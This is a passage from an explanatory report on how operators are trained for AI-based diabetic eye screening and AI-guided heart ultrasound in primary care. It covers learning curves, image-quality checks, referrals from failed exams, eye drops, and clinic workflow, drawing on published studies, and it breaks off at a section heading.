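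The difference between the two nurses is too large to put down to chance, and most of it arose before the software was involved. Nurse 1 failed to obtain a full set of images from about one patient in six, and nurse 2 from one in 30. Of the sets they submitted, the software rejected 31% of nurse 1's and 24% of nurse 2's.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to skill. Hunfeld and colleagues did not report assigning patients to operators at random, and they did not adjust the comparison for age or pupil size, which both mattered a lot. Among the patients whose pupils they measured, only 32% of those with pupils under 3 mm got a result. The hospital also used a second camera model for 47 patients, and 40% of those exams failed to produce a full set of images. But even if nurse 1 had done all 47 exams, the second camera would explain only about 19 of the 75 failures.

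Persistence may have affected the results. Recording "no image" is partly a decision to stop trying. The student never recorded it, and had a higher share of submitted images rejected than nurse 2 did. Nurse 1 examined the most patients but had the worst results, so examining more patients did not guarantee success.

The 63% success rate is far below the 96.1% that Abràmoff and colleagues reported for the same system. Most of the gap probably comes from the ban on retakes and eye drops. In the earlier trial, about 65% of participants' images passed at the first attempt without drops, almost the same as in Karlsburg. The patients were different, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a clinic with poor results should check whether its operators have the time and permission to try again before retraining them.

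### How quickly do beginners improve?

The Karlsburg student's results also give a rare day-by-day record of learning. The share of the student's images that the software could not analyse fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero by the fourth day of practice. The time needed to take all four photographs fell from 219 seconds to 137.

These figures come from one operator and 86 patients, and a few older patients with small pupils could change a day's percentage considerably. But the size of the drop suggests that operators are still learning during their first days of real screening. An operator who goes straight from a short course to a full clinic could leave many early patients without a result. Supervised sessions like the Australian ones put an experienced person in the room during those first days.

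In *Learning curve evaluation upskilling retinal imaging using smartphones*, Jansen, Shah and colleagues (2021) found even faster improvement with a camera attachment for a phone. They gave 14 ophthalmic assistants and 16 ophthalmologists a three-minute introduction, then had each of them carry out ten exams in a row. The whole course took about half an hour. The average exam time fell from 2.17 minutes on the first exam to 0.56 on the tenth, though between consecutive exams, only the change from the first to the second was statistically significant. The assistants remained slower than the ophthalmologists (0.79 minutes against 0.35 at the end), but the quality of their pictures did not differ significantly.

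The conditions were close to ideal. The volunteers were healthy, aged 18 to 32, and had pupils widened with drops. The assistants were optometry students or recent graduates. The study therefore shows how fast someone can learn to handle the device, but it didn't test the operators on harder cases, such as older patients with cataracts. Nurses in ordinary screening may find it harder. In an earlier study that Jansen and colleagues cite, nurses had four hours of training with a smartphone camera, and 80% of their images were usable for clinical decisions.

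Beginners can perform nearly as well as experienced staff if the equipment and protocol give them enough support. The EyeArt trial compared the two groups by running at both primary care sites and eye clinics. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) covers 893 patients at 15 sites. Healio's *FDA clears EyeArt AI system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020) describes the data behind the FDA clearance, which came from 380 patients at seven primary care sites and 275 at four ophthalmology sites.

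Most operators at the primary care sites had never photographed an eye. Tran and colleagues report that these operators obtained usable images at the first attempt in 90% of cases, and in 97% once they could use drops where needed. The eye clinics reached 98%. Sensitivity and specificity did not differ notably between the two kinds of site, so the beginners' photographs seem to have been good enough for the software to find disease.

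These rates are somewhat flattering because they don't count every eye. According to a company statement in Eyewire's *Eyenuk announces FDA clearance for EyeArt autonomous AI system*, the 97% covers only eyes that the reading centre could grade. Eyes that it could not grade, even from photographs taken with widened pupils, were excluded.

The patients probably differed as well. Across all sites, the software could grade 87.4% of eyes without drops. If the primary care sites managed 90% on the same measure, the eye clinics must have done worse than 87.4% despite their experienced staff, most likely because their patients' eyes were harder to photograph. The operators' skill may therefore have differed even though the final rates were nearly equal. Still, the results show that beginners with a good tabletop camera, feedback from the software and eye drops for when they are needed can deliver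 a working service in primary care.

### Does heart ultrasound need more training?

A retinal camera stands on a table and the patient's chin sits on a rest, so the operator only has to line the two up. In heart ultrasound, the operator has to move, tilt and turn a probe against the chest until the beam passes between the ribs and shows the heart in one of several standard cross-sections, called views. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (2025) that body shape, breathing and the exact position of the heart make every exam different.

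The time per image reflects this difficulty. On the first day, the Karlsburg student needed 219 seconds to take four retinal photographs, or just under a minute each. *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices* studied 19 first-term medical students, who needed between 2.5 and 4 minutes for each heart view, even with software guiding them.

In most of these trials, the AI mainly provides that guidance. HeartFocus, the software that Trost and colleagues tested, shows the probe's current position as an oval over an arrow that marks the target, and it records the image automatically once the quality is good enough. Cardiologists then interpret the recordings, so this is not autonomous AI. But the trials still show how much training a beginner needs to capture images that another person or an AI can read.

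Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience, four in France and four in the United States, had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients. Each then scanned 30 patients with AI, and an expert scanned the same patients without it. Five cardiologists judged the recordings without knowing who had made them. All 240 of the nurses' exams were good enough to assess the four main features: the size of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle (the ventricles are the heart's pumping chambers), the function of the left ventricle, and whether there was fluid around the heart.

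The nurses had more trouble with the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. Its size could be judged in 78.3% of their exams, compared with 98.3% of the experts'. Half a day of training was therefore enough for some questions about the heart but not others, so how long a service needs to train people depends on what it wants to find.

The quality of the recordings also depended heavily on the software. When it chose the moment to record, 99.7% of the clips were of diagnostic quality, compared with only 40.5% when the nurse recorded manually. The comparison is not quite fair, because nurses would tend to record manually in patients for whom the software had failed to find a good view. Even so, a nurse with this much training can't simply carry on if the guidance stops working.

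An earlier trial, published in 2021, used a similar amount of training with different software. AuntMinnie's *AI-guided echo helps novice nurses perform ultrasound* reports that the nurses had one hour of teaching and nine practice scans, then each scanned 30 patients, averaging 30 minutes per exam. Cardiovascular Business reported that 98.8% of the scans were good enough to assess the left ventricle and fluid around the heart, and 92.5% were good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle. The newer trial reached 100% for the right ventricle. Better software may be part of the reason, though the patients and probes also differed.

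### Four weeks of training in Malaysia

Heart2Miss, a heart failure screening programme in the Malaysian state of Sarawak, used a much longer course. *Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage* (Foo, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that four biomedical and bioscience graduates spent one week on theory and three on hands-on practice, learning only three views of the heart. They then travelled between six primary care clinics with handheld scanners and screened 1,000 people with diabetes in seven months.

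The operators continued to improve after the course. They captured all three views in 88.0% of the first 400 scans and 92.2% of later scans. The average exam time fell from 11.0 minutes to 8.3.

The 400 scans are the combined total for all four operators, so each had done about 100 if they shared the work equally. Foo and colleagues chose 400 as the dividing line and compared the averages before and after it, which can't show whether most of the improvement came after 20 scans each or after 90. The share of complete exams rose by only four percentage points, which suggests that the graduates were already competent when they left the course.

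One reason the operators in Malaysia needed four weeks, while the nurses in France and the United States managed with half a day, is that the two studies set different tests. In the nurse trial, cardiologists judged by eye whether they could assess the heart. In Malaysia, software had to measure the heart automatically from the recordings, and it can fail on a picture that a cardiologist would find adequate. The software measured the ejection fraction (the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) in 91.1% of patients and the volume of the left atrium in 88.7%.

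CUMIN, a Tunisian study that Foo and colleagues summarise, is a closer comparison. Five nurses had one day of training and scanned patients at home. They obtained an interpretable ejection fraction in 80% of patients and a left atrial volume in 68%. The Malaysian rates are clearly higher, and the extra training may have helped. But scanning someone on their own bed or sofa is harder than in a clinic, and Heart2Miss excluded people with any condition that made adequate images impossible. A third programme, PANES-HF, trained its beginners for two weeks. Together, the three suggest that more training brings more complete exams, but none tested this directly.

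Heart2Miss also relied on experts, despite the "novice" operators in its title. Experienced sonographers checked every scan remotely, and 22.7% of patients went on to a full ultrasound because the first scan was abnormal or incomplete. Four weeks of training was enough with that support, but this doesn't show whether it would be enough for a service in which the software's answer is final.

### Lungs, pregnancy and chest X-rays

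How much training operators need depends heavily on how precisely they have to aim the device, and designers can sometimes make the task easier. In lung ultrasound, operators place the probe on set zones across the chest. They have to find the gap between the ribs, but they don't have to line up a moving organ in a particular cross-section. This should take less practice than a full heart exam, as long as the software or a specialist reads the images.

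Some AI systems for pregnancy ultrasound use what developers call blind sweeps, in which the operator moves the probe across the abdomen along fixed lines without searching for any particular view. The software then estimates the age of the pregnancy from the whole recording. The operator has to learn the path, pressure and speed, but not how to recognise a fetal head on the screen. This reduces the skill required in a way that on-screen coaching alone does not. However, the exam is narrower, and a sweep designed to date a pregnancy won't provide all the information a sonographer could.

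In chest X-ray screening for tuberculosis, AI reads the image but does not change how it is taken. Someone still has to position the patient, get them to hold a deep breath, set the exposure and keep everyone safe from radiation. A programme that employs radiographers can add the software with little extra teaching. One that wants community health workers to take the X-rays would have to train them in radiography first, and national radiation rules may not allow them to do the job. If radiographers can use the software after a short course, that does not show that a beginner could run the whole test after the same course.

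### Keeping the skill

Operators forget the procedure if they don't use it. In Denmark, four of the 16 participants waited more than nine days between the training and their first patient, and remembered noticeably less as a result. One said she had forgotten how to do the procedure. Krogh and colleagues had advised practices to start within a couple of days, but holidays and full appointment books caused delays. The simplest remedy is to book the first patients before setting the training date.

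Operators lose more skill after longer gaps in practice. The Karlsburg student went 196 days without practice when the pandemic restricted access to outpatient services. On the student's return, the software could not analyse 18.8% of the images, up from zero, and taking the photographs took 165 seconds, up from 137. The student had lost about 40% of the improvement in image quality and a third of the improvement in speed. The student was still far better than on the first day, so a returning operator probably needs a short refresher rather than the whole course.

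Infrequent use causes the same problem more gradually. Australian staff complained that they had too few chances to use the system, and they wanted continuing training. Small practices will often have this problem. A practice with 150 patients to screen each year has about three exams a week. If one person does them all, she keeps up her skills, but screening stops when she is ill or leaves. If three people share the exams, each does only about one a week.

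Krogh and colleagues recommend training several people in each practice, mainly because operators help one another. When the Danish staff got stuck, most of them asked a colleague before they opened the brochure. If a practice's only operator leaves, it also loses the person who would have trained a replacement. Videos and on-screen instructions can partly make up for this. Two regular operators seems a sensible compromise for a small practice, though no study has tested the number. Staff who learn only from colleagues may also pick up bad habits, such as never checking image quality.

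Heart ultrasound is harder to sustain in a small clinic. The Malaysian results loosely suggest that an operator needs around 100 scans to reach her best, which would take eight months at three scans a week. Heart2Miss avoided this delay by moving its operators between clinics, so each did about eight scans a week.

None of these studies tested a refresher course, so there is no evidence for a particular interval, such as once a year. It makes more sense to base refreshers on how recently the operator has run the test. Someone returning after several weeks away could practise on a colleague before seeing patients. This should help them remember the steps, but a healthy colleague with large pupils is easier to test than many older patients, so the operator may still need experienced help with the first few.

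A clinic could also track how often each operator's exams end without a result. The two Karlsburg nurses differed by 15 percentage points, which is a clear difference over hundreds of patients. Over 20 patients, it would mean five failures against eight, which could easily be chance. If an operator does one exam a week, it would take much more than a year of records to tell a lapse in technique from a run of patients whose eyes are hard to examine, so it would be quicker to watch her do a few exams.

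## What happens when the image is too poor to read?

Even a skilled operator will take some photographs that nobody can interpret, because the patient has a cataract or small pupils or can't keep still. The software's quality check is supposed to reject these, but it can also reject a photograph that a specialist could have read, or accept one that is too poor to show disease.

### How the quality check works

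A usable photograph must be adequately exposed and focused, and show the right part of the retina. Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, classed an image as readable if less than half of it was obscured or badly exposed, less than half was blurred, and the whole optic disc was visible. The disc matters because abnormal blood vessels that grow there can destroy sight. The criteria are fairly lenient, since a haemorrhage could still lie in the blurred part of a "readable" image.

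Developers train software to score the quality of each new photograph, using images that specialists have labelled. Verily, a health technology company, makes a camera that estimates how clearly each pixel shows the retina, taking account of darkness, glare, blur and haze. It combines the estimates into one score and asks for a retake if the score is below a fixed cut-off. DeepDR, the system in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*, scores artefacts, clarity and field of view separately, which could help an operator work out what to correct.

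Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. Nderitu and colleagues tested their software at three cut-offs on 3,261 handheld photographs from India, using one ophthalmologist's judgement as the standard.

| Cut-off | Readable images rejected (of 2,436) | Unreadable images accepted (of 825) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 554 (22.7%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Middle | 267 (11.0%) | 139 (16.8%) |
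| Lenient | 195 (8.0%) | 185 (22.4%) |

Specialists also disagree about which images are readable. Agreement between two ophthalmologists was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The software's agreement with the first of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.69.

There is good reason to prefer a strict cut-off for image quality. When the software rejects a readable image, the operator and patient both notice, because the operator has to try again and the patient sits through another flash. After enough failures, the patient may have to see a specialist. But if the software accepts an unreadable image, the exam appears to have gone well and the patient goes home with a result that may mean nothing.

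Verily's check is strict. In Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues' *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* (2025), a company study, it flagged 50 of 343 images for a retake, although ophthalmologists could read 30 of them. The ophthalmologists found only one of the 293 accepted images unreadable. Silvestrini and colleagues suggest that a specialist can sometimes spot an obvious lesion in a picture that is poor overall, whereas the check measures only visibility. An unnecessary retake matters little if the next photograph is better, but if the patient has a cataract, every photograph may fail the check.

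### Denmark: both checks failed

The Danish practices that gave their staff an hour's training also took part in an accuracy study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, June 2026). Staff at 10 practices screened 220 people with type 2 diabetes, aged 18 to 70, without using eye drops. Of these, 183 had a standard exam at an ophthalmology practice, on average six weeks later. Two ophthalmologists graded the photographs from that exam without knowing the AI's results.

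The screening software, RetinaLyze, can return a grey result when image quality is too low, but it did not do so for any image. Two experienced reviewers then classed 68 of the practices' photographs (18.6%) as ungradable.

Staff should have caught many of these, because their training told them to judge each photograph and retake poor ones before running the analysis. But they were also told that the software would detect poor images, and the earlier interviews had found that some staff relied on it to do so. The camera made checking harder because it showed each photograph enlarged for two seconds, after which the operator had to reopen the image to inspect it. Krogh and colleagues suspect that some staff didn't reopen the images.

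The 18.6% includes every image on which the two reviewers disagreed. They agreed on 89.2% of images, which implies that both rejected only about 8% and that the other 11% or so in this group were borderline. A reasonable quality check might have accepted many of the borderline images, but it should have flagged at least some of those that both reviewers rejected.

The accuracy analysis covered 336 images, and Krogh and colleagues repeated it without the 62 that were poor.

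| | All images | Without poor images |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 336 | 274 |
| Images with retinopathy | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, detected by the software | 14 | 12 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 73.7% (51.2% to 88.2%) | 80.0% (51.9% to 95.7%) |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 31.1% | 29.3% |
| Negative results that were correct | 98.3% | 98.7% |

The evidence that poor photographs lowered the software's sensitivity by six percentage points is weak. Only four of the 62 poor images came from eyes with retinopathy, and the software detected the disease in two of them. Those four images account for the whole difference, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

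More worryingly, the software found no retinopathy in 58 of the other 62 poor images (94%), compared with 233 of the 274 better ones (85%). The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect from software that looks for red spots, since blur can hide them. Most of these all-clears were correct only because retinopathy was rare in this group. A program that called every photograph clear would have been right 94% of the time. A practice could therefore use a faulty quality check for months without noticing a problem.

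The results are weak evidence of how accurate newer systems are. RetinaLyze has been on sale since 2013 and detects only red lesions, so it misses other signs such as fatty deposits and abnormal new vessels. The study also counted any retinopathy as disease, whereas the US systems refer patients only for more-than-mild disease. Mild retinopathy is harder to spot, so the 73.7% is not comparable with IDx-DR's 87.2%. Still, three of the five missed images apparently showed moderate retinopathy, which the US systems are designed to detect.

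Two exclusions probably made the study's results better than they would be in routine use. It left out people over 70, whose eyes tend to be harder to photograph, and images on which the two ophthalmologists disagreed about whether the eye had retinopathy. Krogh and colleagues concede that dropping those images may have inflated the accuracy.

Dias, Andrade and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a different product in *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening*. They tested a handheld camera, again without drops, on 38 residents of a shelter for older people in São Paulo, Brazil. A retina specialist could not read 22 of the 76 eyes because the lens or another normally clear part of the eye was cloudy. The software still labelled all 76 as normal or abnormal, and the published totals imply that at least four of the unreadable eyes were labelled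 "normal". Only 15 of the residents had confirmed diabetes, so this was not a fair test of how well the software detects retinopathy, but an eye too cloudy to read should not get a "normal" result whether or not the patient has diabetes.

### Thailand: images that nurses thought they could read

Google's researchers encountered the opposite error when they tested an eye-screening system in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the developers had trained the software on high-quality scans.

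A rejected image meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. They sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit a rejected picture. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could be a burden.

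These nurses had more basis for an opinion than a newly trained medical assistant would. Until the AI arrived, they had looked at every photograph before sending it to an ophthalmologist. Most told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise retinopathy but not judge how severe it was. However, their ability varied, so a nurse who saw nothing wrong in a rejected photograph may sometimes have been wrong.

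In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that Google responded by changing the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of automatically referring the patient. This saved some patients an unnecessary trip, but patients whose images were rejected no longer had a fully autonomous test and could no longer count on a same-day result. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the software to handle imperfect images better.

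### What has changed since 2020

Google has licensed its system to partners in India and Thailand, but the quality check was still strict in the largest published review of the system's use. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled one photograph from each of 4,537 patients screened between 2019 and 2023. The software marked 947 (20.9%) ungradable, while ophthalmologists rejected only 596 (13.1%), so the ophthalmologists must have been able to read at least 351 of the photographs that the software had marked ungradable.

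Brant and colleagues say the cut-off was set to favour accurate diagnosis over a high acceptance rate, and that each institution could in principle choose its own. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people, so a clinic with many older patients should expect an above-average rejection rate.

Manufacturers have also improved the cameras. Verily's camera takes up to 30 frames in a fifth of a second and merges them, so a reflection or an eyelash in one frame doesn't necessarily spoil the picture. In the company's study, it failed to capture images from two people, compared with 25 for a conventional camera, probably because the conventional one struggled with small pupils. AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) reports imageability of 99% with one photograph per eye, although about one in ten trial participants had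 eye drops.

In 2024, The Hospitalist reported that 42.5% of photographs taken for AI screening at nine Temple University primary care sites in Philadelphia were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, and a trained photographer took them in the eye clinics. Some of the primary care images showed an eyelid or the curtains. All the operators had received training, but the study's leader suspected that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. Better software can't read a photograph that misses its target, but a quality check can make sure that someone retakes it.

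### How missing results turn into referrals

The share of exams without a result can affect a specialist's workload more than the share of positive results does. Suppose a practice screens 1,000 people, 13.2% of the readable exams are positive (as in the earlier accuracy example), and the practice refers everyone who gets no result. With *u* as the share without a result, the number of referrals is:

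referrals = 1,000 × [*u* + 0.132 × (1 − *u*)]

The table uses three values of *u*. The lowest, 3.9%, is from the IDx-DR trial. The middle one, 20%, is the maximum allowed under that trial's target for operators. The highest, 36.5%, is from the Karlsburg comparison of operators, who could not use drops or repeat a rejected exam.

| Share without a result | Referred with no result | Referred with a positive result | Total referrals |
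|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 39 | 127 | 166 |
| 20% | 200 | 106 | 306 |
| 36.5% | 365 | 84 | 449 |

Referrals rise from about 166 to about 449, although the patients and the software's accuracy stay the same. In the last row, four out of five referrals are people for whom the AI gave no result. Each extra percentage point of missing results adds about nine referrals per 1,000 people screened.

Real programmes have had similar totals. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, report that the Thai programme referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy. An earlier Temple programme, in which eye specialists read the photographs without AI, requested a referral after 51.8% of its exams. Benjamin, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A 15 month experience with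 a primary care-based telemedicine screening program*, found that 54.9% of those requests were due to unreadable photographs.

Having a specialist review rejected photographs, as Google did in Thailand, would reduce these numbers. Ophthalmologists could read 60% of the rejected images in the Verily study and at least 37% in India. Remote review takes less of a specialist's time than a full exam, but it only works if the operator managed to take a photograph and the clinic has a specialist to send it to. Yuan and Lee (2022) caution in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* that it is "implied but unproven" that software judges readability more objectively than busy health workers. A programme could test this by recording how often specialists can read images the software rejects.

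### Why no result must not count as normal

People without a result may be at higher risk than those with one, so it would be dangerous to send them home until next year, even though that would be the quickest way to reduce referrals. Diabetes can make the pupils smaller and raises the risk of cataract, and both make the retina harder to photograph. Advanced retinopathy can also cause bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, which clouds the view.

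In the Temple data, 22 of the patients who attended a referral appointment had come because their photographs were unreadable or showed no retinopathy. Five of them had retinopathy, including one severe case and two of the most advanced form, in which abnormal new vessels grow. Fewer than one in ten referred patients completed an eye exam, so these 22 may not be typical. But the three with severe or more advanced disease could have lost sight if they had waited a year for another test.

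If 5% of the 365 people without a result in the referral example had referable disease, about 18 people would be affected. At the same rate among the 635 with a result, software as sensitive as IDx-DR would miss about four cases. Treating missing results as normal would therefore do more harm than the software's own errors, even if the people without a result were at no higher risk than anyone else.

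A result for only one eye needs the same care. In the Temple programme, 50 patients had one eye with no retinopathy and another that nobody could assess. The Indian programme's rule, sensibly, was to refer the patient if either eye was ungradable, because retinopathy can be worse in one eye. Staff should tell these patients that the test did not work for one eye, and avoid saying that it "didn't find anything".

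Some software also withholds a result when the picture is clear but it is unsure about the disease, and those patients need follow-up too.

### Should non-specialists give eye drops?

Drops are the most effective remedy for many failed exams. Nderitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 70% to 76% of handheld images were gradable without drops and 90% with them.

The IDx-DR trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how drops could affect results and referrals for the 1,000 patients in the referral example. Without drops, about 266 people would get no result, and the practice would refer about 363 in total. If the practice gave drops to those 266, 39 would still have no result and total referrals would fall to 166. About three in four of the people given drops would avoid a referral. Patients who were still referred would probably have drops at the specialist anyway, since a full retinal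 exam normally requires them.

Primary care practices have good reasons to hesitate to use dilating drops. The drops take time to work, then blur patients' vision and make their eyes sensitive to light for several hours, so some can't drive home. In rare cases, they can cause a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure in people with narrow drainage angles. Someone has to ask about this risk beforehand and know what to do if the patient develops eye pain afterwards. Benjamin and colleagues doubted that their primary care colleagues would be comfortable dilating pupils routinely without an eye care provider present, and worried that drops would make visits longer and put some patients off screening.

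Whether staff can use prescription drops may depend on local law, which varies on who may give them and under whose supervision. Primary care sites in the IDx-DR trial used the drops, but a trial protocol does not authorize a medical assistant to give them in an ordinary clinic.

Where the rules allow drops, the best policy is probably to use them only after several failed attempts in a dark room, as the IDx-DR trial and the Indian programme did. Most patients would then avoid the side effects. A nurse or physician could take responsibility for the safety questions, so the camera operator would not have to decide alone. The case for drops is strongest where specialists are far away or have long waiting lists, because each avoided referral spares the patient a long trip or wait.

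A practice next door to an eye clinic could reasonably do without drops and refer people whose exams fail. It would need to agree on the extra appointments with the clinic beforehand. It should also judge a system by its success rate without drops, because manufacturers' headline figures often include patients who had them.

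## What problems arise in the clinic's daily routine?

Even with a good camera and a trained operator, a clinic can struggle to fit the test into its day. The most detailed account of this comes from North Denmark, where 12 general practices screened their own diabetes patients for about four weeks each. *Valuable insights into general practice staff's experiences and perspectives* is based on later interviews with the 21 staff who did the screening, 18 of them nurses. Ten of the practices also supplied the photographs for the Danish accuracy study.

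The interviews show which problems arose but not how often, and nobody timed the exams. Staff may have softened their criticism, because the practices had volunteered, were paid for their time and used the software free of charge, and the two interviewers had also run the training. Failed exams are missing too. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed the 298 patients from the same practices, explains that the study excluded patients when staff could not complete their exams.

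### Space, light and faulty equipment

Staff put the camera wherever there was space, whether on a desk, in a quiet part of a hallway, in an unused consulting room or in one that colleagues also needed. One nurse screened in the laboratory. On the two days a week when others worked there, she swapped rooms with them and they took blood samples in her office. Some practices covered the windows with a large sheet of cardboard. Many staff wanted a properly darkened room, even a small one, and an adjustable table and chair for patients of different sizes.

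Staff often complained about small pupils, and some blamed the lighting. The flash also makes pupils shrink, so staff were told to wait 20 seconds before photographing the second eye. One nurse got her second picture by waiting longer. With another patient, she and a colleague gave up after trying everything they could think of. Squints, eyelashes and drooping lids spoiled other pictures.

The software ran on a remote server, so it couldn't give a result if the connection was lost. Where the researchers couldn't use the practice's own network, they connected the camera to a mobile hotspot on a tablet. One nurse had to switch everything on in the right order, only for the hotspot to disconnect again. She found this "really frustrating" because taking the picture was easy. Offline software avoids this problem, but Scheetz and colleagues found that staff in the Australian clinics, which used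 an offline system, disliked having to transfer each image from the camera to the AI.

In rural Punjab, the electricity supply was a bigger problem. Chauhan and colleagues report that summer power cuts and voltage swings damaged the camera, a laptop adapter and the cables of the camera table. Some images failed to save, so operators had to take them again, and several patients had to come back another day. The team bought new chargers, a voltage stabiliser and a backup generator, which a clinic would need to budget for along with the camera.

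Dirty lenses are a much easier fault to fix. Tran and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found two in which dirty lenses had obscured the retina. If several patients in a row fail the quality check, it is worth cleaning the lens before assuming that their pupils are the cause.

### How long does the test take?

All the Danish staff called the exam quick, and one nurse said most exams took two to four minutes, but the practices set aside 10 to 20 minutes per patient. Some of the extra time was for the research, because staff also had to collect study data, and the researchers had advised them to allow 20 minutes for everything. The rest is needed at any screening visit to seat the patient, wait between flashes, upload the images and explain the result. Staff thought routine screening would add 5 to 10 minutes to the annual diabetes consultation.

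Times from other programmes suggest this is realistic. One of the estimates below comes from *Implementation of Teleophthalmology to Improve Diabetic Retinopathy Surveillance*, an interview study in US clinics where specialists read the photographs remotely.

| Setting | What the time covers | Minutes per patient | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish practices | Taking the photographs | 2 to 4 | One nurse's estimate |
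| US clinics with remote reading | Screening, once staff had a routine | About 10 | Staff interviews |
| Australian diabetes clinics (in Tran and colleagues) | AI screening | 7 on average | Measured |
| German general practice (in Tran and colleagues) | Photographing both eyes | Under 10 for 64 of 75 patients | Measured |
| Indian health centre | Whole screening visit | 28 | Measured |
| Indian patients' homes | Whole screening visit | 48 | Measured |

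The Indian visits took longer partly because the optometrists also examined the patients' eyes. They saw 12 people a day at the health centre and eight a day in people's homes, where they had to carry the equipment, find a shaded room and save the camera's battery. But home visits reached a larger share of eligible people. In the health-centre group, 135 of 335 eligible people declined the test, most often because of the distance, compared with 31 of 231 in the home-screening group.

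For a practice with 150 diabetes patients, an extra 5 to 10 minutes per patient adds 12 to 25 hours a year. That is not much, but it falls in appointments that are already full. The one general practitioner among the Danish interviewees compared the test to a throat swab or a heart tracing and saw no problem with the time it took. He also said that general practice should be very cautious about taking on new tasks until it had more staff.

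### When too many people share the work

In one Danish practice, five people shared the screening because they all found the project exciting. They helped one another, but one of the nurses said each person who took over had to learn to use the camera from the beginning. She thought two people would have been enough. The 12 practices averaged about 25 patients each, so five people sharing the work would each have screened about five patients in four weeks. A nurse elsewhere was glad that she and one colleague had both trained, since each could help when the other got stuck.

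This problem was more serious in a rural programme in New York State. Arya, Koltchine and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Diabetic Eye Care in Rural Primary Care*, studied two clinics whose staff took photographs for an ophthalmologist to read remotely. The staff used the same Topcon camera as several of the autonomous systems, but only some of them felt confident with it. Missing one of the many small steps could stop the images from reaching the ophthalmologist. One patient said the visit "took quite a while because neither of 'em knew how to do it".

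Clinicians offered the test inconsistently because they weren't sure a trained staff member would be there. The two clinics photographed only 39 patients in 18 months, about one a month each, which is far too few to build confidence. The low numbers and the lack of confidence probably reinforced each other.

The US interview study of remote reading found that camera work can end up with a smaller team without the clinic planning it. Physicians and nurses agreed that every nurse who might use the camera should learn the whole process, but a few "superusers" emerged. This is good for skill, as long as the clinic notices how much it depends on them before one leaves.

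### Telling patients the result

The Danish staff told patients their results on the spot. The software, RetinaLyze, gives a green result for no visible changes, yellow for a few and red for more than three. Most staff were confident about passing on results, but a few were only really comfortable with green. One nurse, who had seen only green results and perhaps one yellow, trusted the software but worried about how anxious a patient might become after a red result.

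When a result was yellow or red, most staff reassured the patient that the test was preliminary. This is true, and fair given how many positive results are false alarms, but a patient may take it as permission to skip the eye exam. One nurse was firmer with her only patient with a red result, telling him that the machine was showing something and that he needed to see his ophthalmologist. Staff could combine the two messages by explaining that the exam matters because the test isn't conclusive.

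These conversations may have been easier than they would be elsewhere. Of the 298 patients surveyed, 236 had had eye screening before, and staff noticed that patients often compared the new result with what their ophthalmologist had told them. A service that aims to reach people who never go for eye exams will have more patients who first hear of retinopathy when they get a red result.

Staff described yellow and red results as rare, and some never had one. The figures in the accuracy study imply that the software flagged about 45 of 336 images, or 13%, so it did not flag disease especially rarely. But the 21 operators had only about 14 patients each. With 13% of images flagged, the average operator would have had two to four patients with a flagged eye, depending on how often both eyes were affected, and some would have had none by chance.

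The same thing can happen in much larger programmes. Almanac's *Revolutionizing diabetic retinopathy screening* summarises one that had sent 198 AI cameras to five health systems since 2020. The cameras had performed more than 20,000 screenings, and at least 3,450 people, or about one in six, had a positive result. That averages only about 17 positive results per camera over the whole programme. If several staff shared a camera, each may have had this conversation only a few times.

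Operators therefore get much less practice at telling patients they need to see a specialist, the conversation that matters most, than at giving good news. They can't learn it on the job as they learn to line up an eye, so it would make sense to rehearse it in training, with a colleague playing a patient who is frightened or sees no reason to go.

Alternatively, the clinic can have someone other than the operator give patients their results. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023) describes four US health centres that used LumineticsCore. Some let the operator give the result, while in others the patient's clinician explained a positive one before the patient left. A clinician has more experience of giving bad news and can answer questions about treatment, though they may see no more positive eye results than the operator does. But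 the patient has to wait until the clinician is free.

### Trust with an ophthalmologist in reserve

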